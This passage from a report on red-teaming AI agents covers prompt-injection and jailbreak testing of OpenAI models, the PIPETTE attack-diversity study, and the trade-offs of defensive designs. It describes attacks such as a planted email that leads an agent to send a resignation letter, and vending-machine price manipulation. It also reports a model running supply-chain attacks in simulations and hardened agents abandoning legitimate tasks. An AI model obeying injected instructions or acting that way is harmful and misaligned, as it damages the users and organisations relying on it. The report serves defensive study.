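Few customers seem to demand more openness. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 75% of organisations in Cobalt's survey considered third-party software a top risk, yet 86% used suppliers' tools without proof of security testing. A builder whose customers don't ask for such proof has less reason to pay for a thorough test, and even less reason to publish embarrassing results.

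Builders could share much of what they learn without helping attackers. After repairing a flaw, a company could publish what kind of weakness it was, how much testing it took to find and why the defences failed. Eykholt and colleagues don't name the companies behind the two agents they tested, but they report which protections the developers had relied on, so other builders can check whether their own agents depend on the same ones.

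## Repeated and automated testing, late 2025 to December 2026

A test report quickly goes out of date as the builder switches models or adds tools and attackers think of new methods. Repeating human testing after every change is too slow and expensive, so some developers now automate the attacks and run them all year. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of this, first for its Atlas browser and then for the models behind its products.

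### The attacker built for Atlas

Atlas has an agent mode that clicks and types in the user's browser, much as Comet's assistant does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the agent. The attacker drafts hostile content and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond, including its reasoning. The attacker can revise the draft several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker learns more from each failure than they would.

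In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. Other attacks led the agent through dozens of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in external reports.

When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for improvements to the monitoring and instructions around the model. It keeps training new versions against the best attacker it has. By 22 December 2025, all Atlas users had a model that had been through this cycle. OpenAI also copies techniques it sees real attackers using.

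This is better than rerunning recorded attacks, because an attacker that revises its attempts can look for a way around a repair that blocks only the recorded ones. But OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The company says prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) introduced a stronger attacker for use across the company's models. OpenAI trained it against defending models that were learning at the same time, so it had to find new attacks as they improved. The company keeps GPT-Red in-house because criminals would find it useful.

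OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on a copy of the indirect injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues had reported. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each side made, so some of the gap may come from GPT-Red making more attempts. That would still be an advantage in practice, because software can run overnight.

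A second test, closer to real use, targeted an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got a description of the system and practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI was still testing new safeguards for the machine when it published the result.

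OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train earlier models. One of those earlier versions found a kind of direct injection that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. It works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the new family. That is a big improvement, but a success rate near 10% would still be worrying for an attack that OpenAI has known about for months.

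### GPT-5.6 in figures

On 3 August, OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), first published on 9 July. About 0.05% of direct attacks on Sol succeeded. TechRepublic reported that indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest of the three. Indirect attacks on Sol succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. Each rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the attacker controlled only one message in each attempt.

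A likely reason for the gap is that a model can refuse a user who tries to override the builder, but when the user asks it to read their email, it has to ignore one sentence in a message and still use the rest.

OpenAI got the 0.05% figure by testing GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, whose attacks the model had already trained on. The figure shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but a different attacker might succeed more often.

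A builder who relied on OpenAI's older test, which uses known attacks delivered through connectors, would have been far too confident. On that test, Sol and Terra scored 100% and Luna 99.9%. On a harder set of attacks, delivered through search results and other tools, Sol resisted 91.0%, Terra 94.6% and Luna 89.7%.

The safest version also differed from test to test. Of the three, Luna did best against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, Terra on the search and tools test, and Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's comparison. A builder choosing among them would learn more by running its own application on each version in turn and attacking it, as Fox did with her sample shop.

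According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one hostile email in 35 would still work. If these tests are comparable with those in August, direct failures fell by about four-fifths and indirect failures by about a quarter.

### Jailbreaks in every round

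According to GPT-5.6's system card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch. Some accounts report this finding without limiting it to cybersecurity, but the card doesn't include a similar finding for biology. Some of the jailbreaks let the model work through long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. The testers often developed a jailbreak within hours, and the model seemed to remain as capable as before.

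As with ChatGPT agent, the institute's testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning and immediately see how the filters had classified each attempt. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks the testers reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI had also run automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a common AI chip. It tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the ordinary model. With the original safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, and after OpenAI's repairs it completed none.

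The safeguards may be further from perfect than that last figure suggests. The system card doesn't date the institute's rounds, so it is unclear whether the institute's last jailbreak came before or after these repairs. For now, the safest conclusion is that automated attackers don't replace skilled people who can see how the defences work.

Four private firms, which OpenAI doesn't name, also attacked the safeguards for more than a month from 3 June. They had similar access to the monitor's reasoning and the filters' verdicts. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

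Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute had found a universal jailbreak in the previous model, GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied. The jailbreak took six hours to develop. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that a configuration problem stopped the institute from verifying OpenAI's repair.

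OpenAI tightened the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol so that they block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. They also block some honest users, who can retry their request on a less capable model. A builder whose product helps programmers find security flaws may have to explain to customers why it sometimes stops working.

### Testing the newest models

SecureBio, which had also tested ChatGPT agent, published an unusually clear timetable for a pre-launch test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio got access to OpenAI's newest flagship model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

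SecureBio tested several versions with different safeguards and found that an early one, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop biological misuse. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with all their safeguards on had always refused these requests, so an end-to-end test would have missed the problem. But the UK institute had needed an end-to-end test to find the configuration faults in ChatGPT agent, so testers should examine both the complete product and its separate layers.

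Newer models are not always harder to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier flagship, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI also checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks get worse with GPT-6.2 and had to adjust the point at which the models refuse high-risk requests. A builder who upgrades the model without testing again may therefore make the product less secure.

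Outside tests also measure different things. On 1 December, the UK institute, also known as AISI, published a report on how well the two Astra models could break into a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the safeguards were switched off, so the results don't describe the products customers use. In another of the institute's tests, which examined the model's own conduct, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source projects in 29.2% of runs, using fake identities and malicious code, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. Neither result shows how easily a stranger's email could hijack an assistant.

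Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, in which attackers use hidden instructions, and that the finding also applies to Fable 5. An outside company supplied this test, but it tested a model rather than a finished product. Because "externally tested" can mean different things, a builder should ask what the outsiders attacked and which safeguards were on.

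### Thousands of attacks, but how many kinds?

Automated attackers produce many successful attacks, but *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that a large number means thorough testing. It examines a common procedure in which a developer runs an automated attacker against an agent, collects all the hidden instructions that work, and trains the agent to resist them.

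They compared two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks against a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith looked much better. It broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies in three new ways. They repeated this with a second training method and a second model, Llama-8B. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent.

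| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for good results | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, rewarded for good results | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, copying correct actions | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection of attacks was larger for both models, but agents trained on its attacks did worse in three of the four comparisons. Three of the four differences are only one or two tasks, though, and even the fourth, between 11 and 19, could be due to chance. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend because, as Zorz explains, the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked.

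This experiment shows that a bigger collection of attacks from a more successful attacker doesn't guarantee a better defence. It doesn't show that training on more attacks makes an agent easier to hijack, as people sometimes conclude. The two tools differ in other ways besides the size of their collections, and the researchers did not compare a larger and a smaller sample from the same tool.

He and his colleagues think the tools got stuck because a tool that finds a working trick, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, gets rewarded for using it again on the next task. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick or adding irrelevant text.

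To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They then scored from 0 to 1 how well each tool's list explained a set of attacks the tool had not produced. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's stopped improving early and sometimes fell.

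The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy not yet on its list. It scored about 0.60 and 0.77. This comparison somewhat favours PIPETTE, because the researchers designed it around the same kind of score. But PIPETTE's defence also did well against real attacks. Ready-made attacks almost never worked on the two small models trained with it, and attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times succeeded on at most four of the 40 tasks.

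Developers already knew about the problem. OpenAI had earlier published methods for making automated attacks more varied, and competing against defenders should also push GPT-Red towards new strategies. But OpenAI has not reported how many different kinds of attack GPT-Red found, so outsiders can't judge how well this worked.

### Counting findings

Suppose a testing firm reports 500 successful attacks on the email assistant, and 480 of them pretend that the user's task is finished. The builder has learned a lot about one weakness but very little about a few others. Grouping the attacks by how they entered, what weakness they used and what damage they did would be more useful. The builder could then fix each weakness once and wouldn't count 480 blocked messages as separate repairs.

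Grouping also helps a builder decide whether to continue testing. Statisticians have a simple method for estimating what a search has missed, the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for species they have not yet seen. The chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of successes.

If 200 successful attacks fall into 12 kinds, and six of those kinds have appeared only once, the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is about 6 in 200, or 3%. That would suggest that these testers have found most of what they will find by working this way.

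An estimate close to zero would not show that the product has few weaknesses left. A tool stuck on three tricks would soon stop finding anything new and produce the same estimate. A second tester with different methods is therefore more informative than another thousand attacks from the first. The difference in methods is probably one reason the UK institute still found jailbreaks in a model that OpenAI had attacked for 700,000 chip-hours.

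### Design practices and their costs

Trail of Bits ended its account of the Comet audit with five recommendations for builders. They should map how data moves through the product before deployment, and regularly attack the product with a growing collection of techniques. They should keep their own instructions, the user's input and outside content at separate levels of trust, and give the agent only the permissions it needs. They should also check and monitor what the model reads, as they would any other untrusted input. Trail of Bits gives no costs, but cost is probably why many builders don't follow such advice.

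The builder of the email assistant could separate trusted from untrusted content by letting only the user's requests start an action and using incoming messages only as information. But people also get legitimate instructions by email. If a manager writes to ask for the March report, the user may want the assistant to find it and reply. Under a strict rule, the assistant would have to wait until the user repeated the request.

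The builder also has to enforce the separation outside the model. TechRepublic advises having the application's code check every tool request against what the user is authorised to do. This would stop an assistant from opening a colleague's mailbox, but a hijacked assistant could still forward the user's own invoices, because the user is allowed to.

Least privilege deals with that case better, because an assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need permission to send it. The drawback is a less capable product, or several sets of permissions that engineers must maintain and users must understand. OpenAI advises people using Atlas to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require them, and to avoid vague instructions such as asking it to deal with all their mail. This is good advice, but it requires users to plan each task more carefully, and many of them got an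 agent to avoid that effort.

Builders can also require a person to confirm serious actions. TechRepublic lists payments, use of login credentials, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations. A confirmation step would have caught the resignation letter in the Atlas demonstration if the user had read it before clicking. If an assistant sends 40 messages a day, checking each one for 15 seconds would take the user ten minutes.

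A person who approved every price change at the vending machine would be doing much of the agent's job. A fixed software rule against selling goods far below cost would have prevented two of GPT-Red's three attacks without involving anyone, but the shop would have to give up the occasional clearance sale or let a person arrange it.

Isolation means running the agent or its tools where they can't reach the user's files or the company's internal network, as Microsoft did with FFmpeg. The builder has to pay for the separate environment and move files in and out of it. An isolated agent may also be unable to finish ordinary work, as the restrictions on ChatGPT agent's terminal showed. Isolation does little to protect accounts the agent needs for its work, because it must have access to them.

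Monitoring takes away fewer features than the other practices. TechRepublic recommends recording which tools the agent used, what it accessed, whether the system authorised each action, and any unusual sequence of powerful actions. These records can reveal an attack and help the builder identify who was affected. But they may contain private mail, which gives the builder more sensitive data to protect. Someone also has to be available to respond to alerts, and an alert may come too late, after the assistant has sent the invoices.

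Automated monitors also miss some cases. OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in test sets that the company made difficult on purpose. A more sensitive monitor would probably catch more, but it would also interrupt more people who had done nothing wrong.

### Hardening the model or limiting the damage

A builder can try to make attacks fail more often or limit the harm a successful attack does. The best argument for the first approach, hardening, is that when a developer trains a model to resist hidden instructions, every application that uses the model improves. Users keep all their features and don't have to approve anything. Training cut the success rate of one kind of attack from over 95% to under 10%.

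However, hardening can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. He's Llama model completed 39 of 97 tasks that contained no attack before training, but only 15 after learning to copy correct actions on RL-Hammer's attacks. Some hardened agents learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's work. This loss seems avoidable. Qwen completed 60 of the 97 tasks before training with PIPETTE and 63 after, and OpenAI reports that training with GPT-Red didn't affect GPT-5.6's normal abilities.

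The more serious problem is that hardening leaves some attacks that work, and nobody can say in advance which ones. Suppose a scammer sends one hostile email to each of 10,000 users, and 3% of the emails work. The scammer hijacks 300 assistants, or 30 if the model is ten times as resistant. If the assistant can forward mail, those 30 hijacks still mean 30 stolen mailboxes. If it can only write summaries, even 300 hijacks produce only 300 bad summaries at first, although some users may click on a planted link.

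Limiting what the assistant can do is also practical for most builders. A builder who rents a model can't retrain it and may not know when its resistance to attacks changes, as it did between versions of OpenAI's models. But the builder can choose not to give the assistant a tool for deleting mail. Engineers can also check and correct such limits, as they did with Perplexity's block on local files.

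The case for limits is weakest when the dangerous action is the product's main purpose. For example, an agent that handles a user's correspondence has to read strangers' messages and send replies. Its builder can restrict whom it writes to or what it attaches, but beyond that has to rely on the model.

Most builders should therefore start by limiting actions that can't be undone, such as sending out private files or transferring money, and choose the most resistant model they can afford for everything else. OpenAI's approach is similar: it describes GPT-Red as something to use alongside human testers, outside testers, layered safeguards and monitoring.

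### Who owns the testers

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, used it to improve GPT-5.6 and then used it to measure the improvement. This isn't improper, but it makes independent testers more important. Independence is also harder to judge than when testing firms were mostly small and separate.

OpenAI says it has worked with its outside red-teaming firms over many launches, so they already understand its products. But they may tend to look where they found problems before. A builder could keep an experienced firm and occasionally hire a new one to look for what the first has missed.

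AI developers and security companies have also been buying testing firms. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes software for testing LLM applications. A builder might therefore compare an OpenAI model with a competitor's using a tool that OpenAI owns. The results may be fair, but the builder would be wise to repeat an important comparison with another tool. A testing firm owned by the model's supplier could also satisfy the independence rule in Singapore's pilot, which excluded only the organisation that built or deployed the application.

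A security company that owns a tester may instead be tempted to find problems, particularly those its own filters can fix. Soo-Min Kim suspected this of the firm that tested her team's assistant. The builder can reduce the temptation by asking for advice on design changes as well as products, and by having someone else test the filter.

Under a new arrangement with the US government, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They also agreed to form internal safety teams, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. These commitments are voluntary and concern how the companies manage themselves. They don't require anyone to attack a product before it goes on sale, and they don't cover the far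 larger number of builders who rent the companies' models. An auditor might still ask whether anyone has retested the repairs, which the UK institute could not do for GPT-5.5.
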